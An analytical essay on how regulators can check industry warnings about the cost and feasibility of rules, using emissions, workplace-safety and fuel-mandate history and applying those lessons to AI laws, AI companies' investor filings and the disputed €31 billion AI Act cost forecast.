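The truck dealers' study of the 2004, 2007 and 2010 emission rules makes the most dramatic claim that a regulator underestimated the cost of a piece of equipment. It reports a price increase of $21,000, against an EPA forecast of $5,000, and puts the EPA's average underestimate at a factor of two to five. American Truck Dealers collected the data itself and published the study with NADA.

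Heavy Duty Trucking gives examples of the invoice surcharges behind that result, from about $4,200 on some Western Star trucks to more than $9,200 on a Peterbilt built to the 2010 standard. Some of this may have been profit, but the EPA's forecast was right only if compliance accounted for less than a quarter of the $21,000. If compliance accounted for half, the forecast was still too low by a factor of two. Settling the question would require manufacturers' own cost records.

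Truck buyers' behaviour provides some support for the dealers. Orders surged before each of the three deadlines and fell afterwards, as buyers tried to get trucks with the older engines. Because buyers were spending their own money, their orders are better evidence than an invoice label that they expected the new trucks to be worse value. The orders don't show how much worse, and part of the buyers' reason was reliability, since the new engines broke down far more than the EPA had expected. The dealers say the technologies the EPA had counted on never reached the market.

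The EPA tried to price equipment that did not yet exist. RAND had a similar problem when it forecast the cost of phasing out CFCs, which new chemicals made cheaper than it had expected. A cost forecast is less reliable when the technology is unproven, but a regulator cannot tell from that alone whether the forecast is too high or too low.

The high-mounted brake light, required on American cars since the 1980s, is a more modest case, and here both sides' forecasts survive. GAO reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) predicted a cost to the buyer of $4.13 to $7.07 a car. Industry predicted $8 to $17. NHTSA later calculated the cost from the parts carmakers had used and got about $9.

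The result was 1.3 to 2.2 times the agency's forecast, depending on which end of the range is used, and near the bottom of industry's range. At the midpoints of their ranges, the agency's forecast was about $3.50 too low and industry's about $3.50 too high, so the average of the two would have been almost exactly right. The agency made its forecast in 1982, so inflation may account for some of its error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a much higher price increase, $27, but it gets such figures from the manufacturers and does not analyse them independently.

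Air bags are a similar case. In 1984 NHTSA estimated the cost of a driver's air bag at $220, while industry analysts estimated about $600. By 1992, according to GAO, buyers were paying between $224 and $800, and one industry official put the usual cost at less than $400. GAO could not determine whether agencies or companies were generally closer to the truth, because carmakers seldom price such equipment separately.

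GAO also explains why an agency's estimate might be too low. Agencies tended to assume lower mark-ups by manufacturers and dealers than industry did. They also averaged costs across the industry and assumed large production runs, although some models sold in small numbers and cost more per car to adapt. An AI regulator would similarly underestimate what a safeguard costs small developers if it based its estimate on the largest ones.

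### Clean-up, and the trouble with counting

Clean-up programmes have run over budget more consistently. Superfund, the federal programme for toxic waste sites, began after the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Goodstein and Hodges say in The American Prospect that people expected the programme to deal with a handful of similar sites. It grew to cover far more than a thousand, and the average site cost 44 per cent more than planned.

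The number of sites mattered much more than the overrun at each one. A programme that expected to clean 20 sites at $10 million each would budget $200 million. If each site cost 44 per cent more, the total would rise to $288 million. If there were also 1,000 sites instead of 20, it would rise to $14.4 billion. An engineer could have estimated the cost of a typical site fairly well and still given Congress a total that was far too low.

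Goodstein and Hodges also report that in 1972 the EPA estimated the country needed $12.6 billion for a standard level of sewage treatment, and that spending on sewage treatment over the next decade exceeded $160 billion. Those figures may not cover the same work, so the true error was probably less than thirteenfold.

Harrington and colleagues suggest that the politics of such programmes are different. A company complains when a rule costs it more than the agency predicted, but when an agency pays contractors to clean up a site, both benefit from a larger programme and neither wants to draw attention to the rising bill. This explanation is incomplete, because new technology that makes regulation cheaper than expected should do the same for public works, and Harrington and colleagues admit to being puzzled that it so rarely seems to. One study did find that federal water projects more often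 cost less than forecast.

Ordinary regulations can have the same counting problem. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Fraas and Lutter of five hazardous-waste rules. For three of the rules, the EPA had left out the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. The rules did cover them, and when the agency later exempted them, it estimated the saving at $200 million. Fraas and Lutter treat that saving as a cost missing from the original forecasts. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI law with a capability threshold should first check how clearly the law defines which models it covers.

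Experience with a similar project can also mislead. In the 1880s, French engineers underestimated the cost of a canal across Panama in good faith because they relied on a single comparison, the Suez Canal, where the work had been much easier.

### Rules that require procedures

The cases so far mostly involve equipment or products, such as filters, engines and fuels. AI laws mostly require procedures, such as risk assessments, incident reports and audits. The usual reasons compliance costs fall apply less clearly to procedures. Suppliers compete to sell cheaper scrubbers, but much of the cost of a procedure is the time of managers and specialists.

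Researchers disagree about how much management time and other hidden costs, which agencies leave out of their forecasts, add to the cost of compliance. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of the steel industry in which each dollar of reported spending on pollution control raised a company's total costs by as much as $12. Another study, of eleven industries, found an increase of only about 80 cents per dollar, because companies saved money elsewhere. Those studies measured spending on pollution control as a whole, so neither figure applies to an AI audit, but together they show that the full cost of compliance can differ greatly from the direct expenses.

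Critics of industry rely on reviews that compare cost forecasts with outcomes, but those reviews all omit three of the closest parallels to AI rules. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes American public companies assess their internal financial controls, and requires an auditor's check for many of them. The conflict-minerals rule makes companies report on whether certain metals in their products may have financed armed groups in central Africa. The European Union's REACH regulation makes companies register chemicals and submit safety data. A rule-setter therefore can't use a ratio from the reviews to judge whether companies exaggerated the cost of audits, reports or registrations.

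The Office of Technology Assessment did examine two workplace rules with a large procedural element, and they point in opposite directions.

The first rule, from 1987, dealt with grain dust explosions. OSHA required grain elevators and mills to adopt a plan for cleaning up dust, prepare for emergencies, train workers, issue permits for dangerous work such as welding, and make some changes to equipment. OSHA expected the rule to cost $41.4 million to $68.8 million a year, before counting the damage it would prevent. Industry predicted higher costs and lower benefits, and the two sides argued over the figures for some time.

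Nobody had good data on what companies then spent. But few if any facilities closed because of the rule, fewer than industry's figures had implied, and deaths from dust fires and explosions fell by nearly 60 per cent. This fits the familiar pattern of exaggerated warnings. However, OSHA had already rejected a much stricter limit as infeasible. The rule required immediate cleaning of the most dangerous areas of grain elevators once dust was an eighth of an inch deep, and the rejected limit was one sixty-fourth of an inch. Nobody knows whether OSHA was right to reject it, because no company had to meet it.

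The second rule, from 1988, concerned mechanical presses that stamp metal parts. An operator normally starts each stroke with a switch. Some European factories instead used an electronic sensor to start the press automatically, and this had improved both safety and productivity. OSHA decided to allow the sensors in the United States, mainly on the condition that an independent organisation approved by OSHA checked each system at installation and at least once a year afterwards. The agency expected the change to cost companies $49 million to $77 million a year and save them about $182 million.

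OSHA had expected testing laboratories and industry bodies to do the checking, but The Fabricator, a metalworking trade magazine, reported years later that none had sought OSHA's approval. One Ohio company, Interlake Stamping, had used the sensors since 1976 under a special exemption, and in 26 years none of its workers was injured while using them, so the sensors themselves were not the problem.

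The Office of Technology Assessment blames the economics of certification. Insurers and other possible certifiers saw little profit and a serious risk of being sued, especially because workers might disable the safety system. OSHA had based its analysis on evidence from about 1984 and did not update it before issuing the rule, although product-liability lawsuits increased sharply in the meantime. An update would probably have revealed the problem. Meanwhile, manufacturers began to buy a different safety device that needed no outside certification.

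The requirement for outside checks then proved hard to remove. In a later review, OSHA considered revising or abolishing it, but decided to update the whole standard for mechanical presses instead. The sensor rule was still in effect in September 2025, when OSHA was renewing approval for the rule's paperwork, according to the agency's *Federal Register* listing.

This is the closest of these cases to a law that requires outside audits of AI developers, such as the one in Illinois. One important difference is that a compulsory audit creates its own demand, whereas certifiers under the press rule had no guaranteed customers because companies could ignore the rule and keep their old switches. Even so, there are only a few frontier developers, and an auditor that approves a model which later causes a disaster could face enormous claims. A developer that says no competent auditor will accept the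 job on the law's terms might therefore be telling the truth. Before they vote, legislators can find out by asking auditors.

### Which signs were visible in advance?

Companies met the vinyl chloride limit even though nobody had met it when it was set, so the lack of a precedent does not by itself show that a requirement is risky. The table compares that rule with the cases in which a requirement or an expected method failed. It also includes ethylene oxide, where hospitals met the limit that OSHA chose.

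| Rule | What already existed | Who had to supply the missing part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic fuel | No commercial production | Fuel producers, although the duty fell on refiners | Almost no fuel by 2012 |
| Lead at smelters | Controls that could reach about 100, twice the new limit | Smelters and developers of new processes | Most plants above even the old limit in 1994 |
| Zero-emission cars | Expensive batteries with limited performance | Carmakers, battery makers and willing buyers | Requirement repeatedly relaxed |
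| Checks on press sensors | Working sensors, but no certifiers | Independent organisations | No certifiers |
| Vinyl chloride | Familiar controls, not yet proven at the new limit | Mostly the companies themselves | Limit met within 18 months |
| Ethylene oxide | Known controls | Mostly the hospitals themselves | Most hospitals complied within 18 months |

In the four failures, the organisations that had to comply depended at least partly on someone the rule did not bind, while in the two successes they could do most of the work themselves. Such dependence looks like a better warning sign than novelty. The pattern also fits Anthropic's claim that it cannot protect model weights against the most capable governments without help from national security agencies.

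However, six cases picked with the outcomes already known can't establish that requirements fail when companies depend on an outsider to comply. CFCs are an obvious exception. Carmakers depended on chemical companies to invent a new coolant for air conditioners, which they did. Such dependence is a reason to investigate the outsider's progress before concluding that the requirement will fail.

A regulator can also be right about an industry as a whole and wrong about part of it. In 1989 OSHA revised its exposure limits for about 425 substances at once and judged whether companies could comply by looking at broad industrial groups. An appeals court rejected this approach in 1992 because averages across a group could hide large differences between its industries. Two years later the same court sent back part of OSHA's cadmium rule. OSHA had studied the nearly 100 affected industries in considerable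 detail, but the companies it used to represent makers of dry colourings were not typical of that industry. Similarly, a single AI developer may be right that a rule is infeasible for it, even if its competitors could comply. Some AI safeguards do not yet work for any developer, and assessing those cases requires evidence about the safeguard itself.

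## How can a regulator test a claim it cannot check directly?

A company that warns a regulator that a rule will ruin it must also describe its main risks to investors, decide how much to spend on complying, and compete with other companies that face the same rule. The regulator can observe much of this without access to the company's laboratories or private accounts, and can compare it with the warning.

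### What companies tell their investors

In 1970 Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, said that the bill that became the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles" and threatened the entire American economy. But in its annual report for that year, issued in March 1971 after the bill had become law, Ford told shareholders, "We have no doubt that our industry will continue to grow".

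Coleman, a law professor, quotes both statements in a study that used the American renewable fuel mandate to test whether companies give regulators and investors different accounts of the same rule. Listed American companies must describe the most important risks to their business in an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. In *Two Audiences, Two Stories*, a summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Coleman argues that investors can sue over a misleading report, whereas a company faces no penalty for deceiving a regulator. That goes slightly too far, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about a fact is a crime, but it would be very hard to prove that a gloomy forecast was a lie.

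The mandate was a good subject because the EPA set a new requirement every year, and companies commented each time. Coleman paired each comment that a listed company made on the rules for 2010 to 2013 with the first annual report the company filed after the EPA settled that year's requirement. This gave him 56 pairs from 36 companies. Sixteen companies, mostly in the oil industry, opposed the mandate, and 20, mostly ethanol producers and related businesses, supported it. Each side supplied 28 pairs. One coder sorted the statements about the mandate into 59 categories, and Coleman counted how many different harms and benefits each company predicted for itself. If a company called the mandate infeasible three times in one comment, he counted that as one harm.

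Opponents named an average of about three harms in each comment to the EPA and fewer than one in each annual report. Thirteen of the 16 named more harms to the EPA than to investors. Some opponents that had called the requirements infeasible told investors they were well placed to meet even the higher targets planned for later years. Shell's American fuel business told the EPA that without changes the mandate would limit the supply of petrol and cause "severe economic harm". Its parent company told investors only that such policies were expanding the market for biofuels, and that the company was one of the world's largest biofuel producers.

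Supporters named slightly more effects to investors than to the EPA. Coleman takes this as evidence that annual reports do not simply give less detail, since supporters would then have named fewer effects there too. Another possible explanation is that the mandate was central to an ethanol producer's business, so the producer's investors needed to hear about it, while for a global oil company it was one concern among many.

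### When both statements can be true

Coleman points out that even Ford's two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Iacocca could have believed that the Act as written would stop car production, and that his warnings would get it softened in time. The EPA later postponed some of the limits.

Wong, an SEC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, objects more broadly in *Puffery or Promises* (2017), arguing that counting negative statements cannot show that any one of them was false. He imagines a company that tells one audience it is better placed than its competitors to adapt to a proposed rule, and tells another that an identical rule raised production costs at its overseas factory by 37 per cent. Both statements could be true if the competitors' costs would rise even more.

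A company also has to tell investors only what is material, which roughly means what a reasonable investor would consider important. So a true complaint can fail Coleman's test, as the biofuel mandate shows. Oil companies were right about the missing cellulosic fuel, but the credits they had to buy instead cost the whole industry only about $7 million for 2011, a trivial amount for a company like ExxonMobil. Such a company could truthfully tell the EPA that the requirement was impossible and leave it out of its annual report. The limit on how much ethanol ordinary cars can use was potentially much more expensive, so leaving that out is harder to excuse.

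Comparing what a company tells different audiences is therefore a better test of claims that a rule would ruin it than of claims that compliance is impossible. If a company tells legislators that a rule would force it to close, but its annual report does not mention the rule, the discrepancy needs explaining, because closure would matter to any investor. Wong thinks a regulator could reasonably discount the claim of closure in such a case without proving fraud. An agency only has to decide how much weight each comment deserves, and courts give its predictions considerable deference.

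A company can avoid the comparison by letting someone else make the alarming claim. Wong notes that many companies in Coleman's study endorsed comments by trade associations, which do not usually file reports for investors.

Smith (2017), in *A Bridge Too Near*, doubts that comparing comments with annual reports can settle a regulatory question, because the two differ so much in detail, technical focus and political purpose. But he describes a case where comparing documents worked. In the early 1990s International Paper asked shareholders to reject an environmental proposal, telling them that it had dealt with environmental matters appropriately and was at the forefront of its industry. Its annual filing with the SEC showed that it had pleaded guilty to felonies and agreed to pay substantial fines. Two courts found the statement to shareholders misleading. They could do so because they were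 comparing claims about the company's past conduct, whereas a warning about a new rule is a prediction.

Coleman proposes that regulators ask companies to attach the relevant parts of their securities filings to their comments, and give particular consideration to comments that include them. A company would then have to share its warning with investors to get full credit for it. The weakness is that a company may lose very little by adding a warning to a filing. Wong explains that courts are less likely to hold a company liable for a wrong prediction if specific cautionary language accompanied it, so the company's lawyers already have a reason to include warnings.

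### What AI companies tell theirs

Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the prospectus's section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Repeating Coleman's count on this document would almost certainly turn up more harms than Anthropic's statements to legislators contain, whether or not Anthropic exaggerates to legislators.

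The content of Anthropic's statements about regulation is more informative than their volume. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes several passages in which Anthropic told investors that it had advocated regulation of frontier AI and expected to continue. Anthropic also said that the measures it supports could "increase our compliance burdens", affect when it releases models and slow its growth. None of the passages gives a figure.

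Anthropic has mostly presented regulation to legislators as desirable. It endorsed California's S.B. 53, and Politico reported in October that the company was quietly promoting its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing lists Anthropic as an opponent of S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, but the company's position changed. It asked for amendments in July 2024, and after legislators made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

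Anthropic has emphasised the benefits of regulation to legislators and the costs to investors, while the oil companies did the reverse. This gives a regulator no reason to think that Anthropic inflates costs when it lobbies. The company might even understate them if it expected a law to hurt its rivals more. But prospectuses list unlikely harms as well as likely ones, so the warnings to investors are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects.

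A regulator could also compare Anthropic's argument that it cannot slow down alone with what the company tells investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making a similar argument: Anthropic will allow outside evaluators inside the company, but it will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also takes its core business plan to be using AI to speed up AI research, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. On this reading, Anthropic has told both audiences that falling behind would do it serious harm. That consistency is mildly reassuring, but investors may be glad to hear that the company will not slow down alone, even if regulators are not. Comparing statements to two audiences reveals most when a company has opposite incentives with each, and here Anthropic can use the same argument with both.

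Anthropic also gave two warnings about regulators themselves. It said that they had used its disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than they scrutinized less transparent competitors. It also said that its positions on AI safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If regulators do treat open companies more harshly than secretive ones, companies will disclose less, and comparisons of this kind will become less useful.

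Alphabet, Google's parent company, is vaguer about its compliance costs. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 describes the costs of complying with recent laws as "high" and likely to increase, partly because some of the laws conflict. That sentence gives no figure and covers privacy, competition and online content as well as AI. Alphabet mentions the California and New York laws on frontier AI only as examples of laws that impose safety and reporting duties. If Google told a legislator that outside audits would cost it $50 million a year, nobody could check that against Alphabet's annual report.

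SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and filed a prospectus in May. SpaceX named the European Union's AI Act and the California and New York laws as risks for xAI, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. SpaceX's June amendment, the *S-1/A*, also listed changing regulation among several uncertainties facing the AI industry. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had publicly supported S.B. 1047, which was stricter than either state's law. His support is consistent with these disclosures, since someone can favour a law and still expect it to cost money.

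One of SpaceX's warnings is more useful because it partly concerns the past. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that SpaceX said it could lose access to certain markets because of regulatory inquiries, and that this had already happened. A regulator can investigate which markets the company lost access to, for how long, and how much revenue it lost as a result.

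When a company claims that a safeguard would ruin it, the financial accounts in these filings are better evidence than the warnings. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a safeguard that cost $100 million a year would take about 0.15 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic could not plausibly call that ruinous, though it could still object that the safeguard was wasteful or slow.

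### What companies pay to avoid a rule

Companies' choices can also reveal what a rule costs them. For example, the market price of a sulphur dioxide permit shows roughly what it costs power companies to remove one more ton, regardless of what the industry told Congress.

Most rules create no such market, but some contain loopholes that serve the same purpose. In a 2011 article in the American Economic Review, the economists Soren Anderson and James Sallee used one to estimate what American fuel-economy standards cost carmakers. The standards set a minimum average fuel economy for each company's new vehicles. Companies could raise their official average by selling flexible-fuel vehicles, which run on either petrol or a blend that is mostly ethanol. The official formula assumed that drivers would use the blend half the time and counted each gallon of it as only 0.15 gallons of fuel. Most owners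 hardly ever bought the blend, so carmakers got credit for fuel savings that mostly did not happen.

Suppose all of a company's cars get 25 miles per gallon on petrol and would get 18 on the blend. Under the formula, a flexible-fuel version counts as about 41 miles per gallon. Converting about one car in ten raises the company's official average from 25 to 26. If the conversion costs $150 a car, that extra mile per gallon costs about $15 per car sold.

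The company could have raised its average by making its cars more efficient instead. It would have done so if that had cost less than $15 a car, and would have converted more cars if it had cost more. A company that uses the loophole, but less than the law allows, therefore shows that its next real efficiency improvement would cost about as much as the loophole does. If it has used the loophole to the legal limit, the calculation gives only a minimum for the cost of that improvement.

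Anderson and Sallee estimated in this way that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers $9 to $27 a vehicle. A company deciding whether to use the loophole would weigh lost sales and weaker performance as well as the cost of parts, so the estimate includes costs that engineers' estimates often leave out. But it applies only to a small change in the standard as it then stood, and a much tighter standard could cost far more for each additional mile per gallon. The method also assumes carmakers chose the cheapest way to comply.

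AI laws based on training compute could produce similar evidence. If a developer keeps a model just under the threshold when a larger one would have earned it $30 million more after training costs, it must expect the legal duties to cost at least $30 million. If developers regularly cross the threshold for only slightly more expected profit, the duties are probably cheap. A regulator would have to estimate the lost profit, which is difficult, and rule out other reasons for stopping at that size, such as a shortage of chips.

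### The catalytic converter

The dispute over the limits that alarmed Iacocca lasted more than a decade. It shows what a regulator can learn from a company's research spending, its rivals and its suppliers, and how much the outcome can depend on who has to prove what.

In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90 per cent in the main pollutants from new cars. Limits on hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide would apply to 1975 models, and a limit on nitrogen oxides to 1976 models. Chen and colleagues describe the limits as deliberately technology-forcing, and report that carmakers mostly attacked them as unreasonably expensive, and less often as impossible. Chrysler, the smallest of the three big American carmakers, protested the most. In 1973 it bought a full-page advertisement in The New York Times to argue that the rules would cost drivers a lot for little benefit.

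The companies had a reasonable complaint about time. Ford said it needed 44 to 60 months to make a significant design change, and the law gave it about 44 months before the 1975 models were due to go on sale.

Congress had let carmakers apply to the EPA for a one-year delay, but it placed the burden of proof on them. Among other things, a company had to show that it had made every good-faith effort and that effective technology was not available. Five companies applied in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, turned them all down in May.

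The good-faith condition gave regulators a reason to look at research budgets. Chrysler was spending only 10 to 16 per cent as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford, which raised suspicions that it was stalling. Its size does not fully explain the difference, because its sales were about a third of General Motors' and half of Ford's. Low spending weakens a company's claim that it has no solution, because a company that has barely looked for one can make that claim truthfully. However, low spending does not show that a solution exists.

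Several carmakers took the EPA to court, and a federal appeals court decided the case, *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, in February 1973. The judges agreed that the companies had to prove that the technology was unavailable. The companies had shown that hardly any of several hundred test cars had met the limits after 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required the controls to last. The EPA had responded with predictions, adjusting the test results for improvements it expected in catalysts and fuel. The court held that the companies' evidence was strong enough to require the EPA to show that its predictions were reliable. It found that the EPA had not done so and sent the decision back to the agency.

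The judges also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary delay would mean somewhat dirtier new cars for one year. Refusing a necessary delay might shut down a major carmaker and put large numbers of people out of work. The court suspected that the government would relax the limits at the last minute to prevent this, leaving a company that had spent heavily on complying worse off than a rival that had not. The judges were less sympathetic about consumer choice, saying that as long as the industry could meet the general demand for cars, the preferences of "hot rodders" should not outweigh clean air.

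This reasoning depended on how little one year's new cars add to the country's pollution. A regulator deciding whether to postpone protection against catastrophic misuse of AI could not assume that a year's delay would do so little harm, and might reasonably demand stronger evidence from the developer.

Meanwhile, a rival had produced evidence that could disprove a claim of impossibility. In late 1972 the EPA tested Honda's new CVCC engine, which met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. A spark lights a fuel-rich mixture in a small chamber, and the flame then burns a mixture with much less fuel in the main cylinder, which leaves less pollution. American companies could reply that Honda made only small cars, but Honda then adapted the design to a full-size Chevrolet, which also met the limits. Even so, a prototype did not show that General Motors could build millions of these engines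 by the autumn of 1974, and the CVCC did not meet the nitrogen oxide limit planned for 1976.

Catalyst manufacturers also gave the EPA test results, although they stood to gain from a rule that created demand for their product. Lead ruins catalysts, and carmakers could not provide unleaded petrol themselves, so the EPA required larger petrol stations to sell it from July 1974.

After the court's decision, the EPA granted the one-year delay and set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. Most carmakers then fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models. The table shows what happened to the original limits, in grams per mile.

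| Pollutant | Original limit | Original date (model year) | Limit for 1975 models outside California | Original limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981, but 1983 for cars with waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | From 1994 |

The one-year delay became five years or more because Congress and the EPA kept extending it. In 1975 the EPA postponed the limits again, partly because it feared that catalysts were producing sulphuric acid. Congress amended the law in 1977 to delay all three limits further and loosen the one on nitrogen oxides. About a third of petrol cars in the 1981 and 1982 model years also got waivers for carbon monoxide. After that the limits stayed in place despite attempts to weaken them, and a company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded them.

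Nobody knows whether carmakers could have met the original limits in 1975, because they never had to. They were clearly capable of large cuts, since the interim limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were already 83 per cent below the emissions of a car with no controls. The original limits would have required cuts of about 95 per cent. The nitrogen oxide limit took longest, but it may have been possible before 1994. California required 0.4 grams per mile during the 1980s, though it allowed about twice as much carbon monoxide as the federal government did.

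The carmakers' strongest claim was that they needed more time, and their weakest was that the rule threatened the industry. Honda's engine was good evidence that a car could meet the 1975 limits, but poor evidence of how fast Detroit could retool. An AI regulator could also compare rivals, because some developers already run safeguards that others lack. If one company has a working safeguard, a competitor that calls it impossible should have to explain how its own models or customers differ.

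### How courts judge feasibility

The law that created OSHA requires it to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In 1981 the Supreme Court took "feasible" to mean capable of being done, and held that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of a toxic-substance standard exceeded its costs. Lower courts had by then worked out what OSHA did have to show, most fully in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, the 1980 decision that upheld the workplace lead standard.

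To show that a limit is technologically feasible, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical company in an industry can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. It does not have to prove that every company will succeed. It may rely on what the most advanced plants have achieved or, as in the vinyl chloride case, on technology still under development if the evidence is good enough.

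The economic test also applies to the industry as a whole. OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of the costs and show that they probably will not threaten the industry's existence or its competitive structure. A standard can pass even if it means "disaster for some marginal firms", so a company cannot defeat one just by proving that it would go bankrupt. It would have to show that the standard would bankrupt much of the industry or leave the market to a few large companies.

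As a rough rule, OSHA examines an industry more closely if compliance would cost more than 1 per cent of revenue or 10 per cent of profit. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11 per cent. If Anthropic's figures stood for the industry's, an AI rule would have to cost about $168 million a quarter to reach the revenue threshold and about $185 million to reach the profit threshold.

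Once a court has upheld a standard, OSHA can presume that compliance is feasible. A company that disagrees can apply for an exemption or contest an enforcement action, but in either case it has to prove that its own circumstances are different. This stops one struggling company from blocking a rule for everyone, while still giving it a chance to show that it cannot comply.

OSHA's test would be awkward to apply to frontier AI because it assumes an industry with many companies. Only a handful of developers train the most advanced models, so there may be no typical company, and losing two "marginal" ones could change the industry's competitive structure. The test applies to standards that OSHA writes, so legislators do not have to meet it. A new federal AI regulator would probably face some version of it in court, depending on how Congress worded the regulator's powers.

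AI rule-setters could more easily copy the practice of treating each company separately. A law could apply a safeguard to every frontier developer and let any of them request more time. The developer would have to show what it had tried, why those attempts had failed, and why a method that worked for a competitor would not work for it. Chrysler's example suggests that the regulator should also ask how much the developer had spent trying.

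## What have AI companies said that rules would cost, and what happened?

Companies and their allies have warned about the cost of AI rules since at least 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Nobody can yet calculate an overstatement ratio for any of these warnings. Few AI rules are old enough for a study of their actual costs, the duties behind the largest forecasts have not started, and legislators rewrote or dropped several others after companies objected. Some things are easier to check, such as whether a company that threatened to leave did so, and whether a deadline was as unrealistic as its critics claimed.

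### The €31 billion forecast

The best-known estimate came from a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. Its report *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Tech Monitor describes the think tank's parent body, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), as pro-industry.

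The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) forecast a far lower total compliance cost of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Paying someone to verify compliance could add another 50% to 100%. Mueller's figure was at least 62 times the Commission's estimate of compliance costs, although both drew on the same background study.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led that study, objected within months. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains where the €31 billion probably came from. The study had estimated that compliance could add 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system, and Mueller seems to have applied that rate to all AI investment in Europe. But the expensive duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, and the study assumed that these were 10 per cent of the total. The 17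 per cent figure was also for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

If €31 billion is 17 per cent of the total, Mueller must have assumed total investment of about €182 billion.

| Calculation | Cost up to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 17 per cent of all AI investment | €31bn |
| 17 per cent of the tenth that is high-risk | €3.1bn |
| 4 to 5 per cent of that tenth, using the Commission's rate | €0.7bn–€0.9bn |
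| The Commission's published range | €0.1bn–€0.5bn |

Most of the error therefore came from the estimate of how many systems the law would cover. Anyone could have found it in 2021 by reading the draft law, without waiting to see what companies spent.

The Commission's figure had weaknesses too. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, questioned the 10 per cent assumption in a letter, *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), because the draft defined "high-risk" so broadly. Mueller made a similar point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). He also said his own figure included the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to show that it meets a standard. Commission staff replied that they had left that cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system.

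The omitted cost is large for a company that has no such system. CEPS estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A cost table published with the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives the one-off cost of meeting the Act's main requirements as €6,000 to €7,000 per application. Setting up the system would therefore cost at least 27 times as much as meeting the requirements the Commission counted. The Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave the draft assessment a negative opinion. Haataja and Bryson also criticised the Commission's analysis in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* CEPS accepted that the real cost could be higher or lower than its estimate.

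Neither forecast has had a proper test, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. By the end of 2025, companies had no costs from these duties beyond any money they spent on preparing. Both forecasts for 2025 were too high if taken literally, but only because the rules had not yet taken effect.

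Industry and researchers still cite the old cost figures despite the criticism of them. In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the €31 billion figure in its headline. Its text gives the association's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year, or €16.5 billion over five years, which is about half the headline figure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites costs of up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total expense, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. CEPS had suggested in 2021 that Mueller reached his own €400,000 figure by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. A legislator who sees the same figure in several places may be seeing repetitions of one estimate from 2020.

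### Impossible, or unwelcome?

AI companies themselves have rarely given cost figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to an infeasibility claim in May 2023. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but could "cease operating" in the EU if it failed, because "there are technical limits to what's possible". *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that his main concern was that the draft might classify models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. The article does not specify which requirement he thought was technically impossible.

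Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). OpenAI could not have solved a hard engineering problem in two days, so his first statement was a poor guide to what the company would do. But OpenAI never had to meet the requirements in that draft, so Altman may have been right about them. Lawmakers later wrote separate duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI has stayed in Europe under those.

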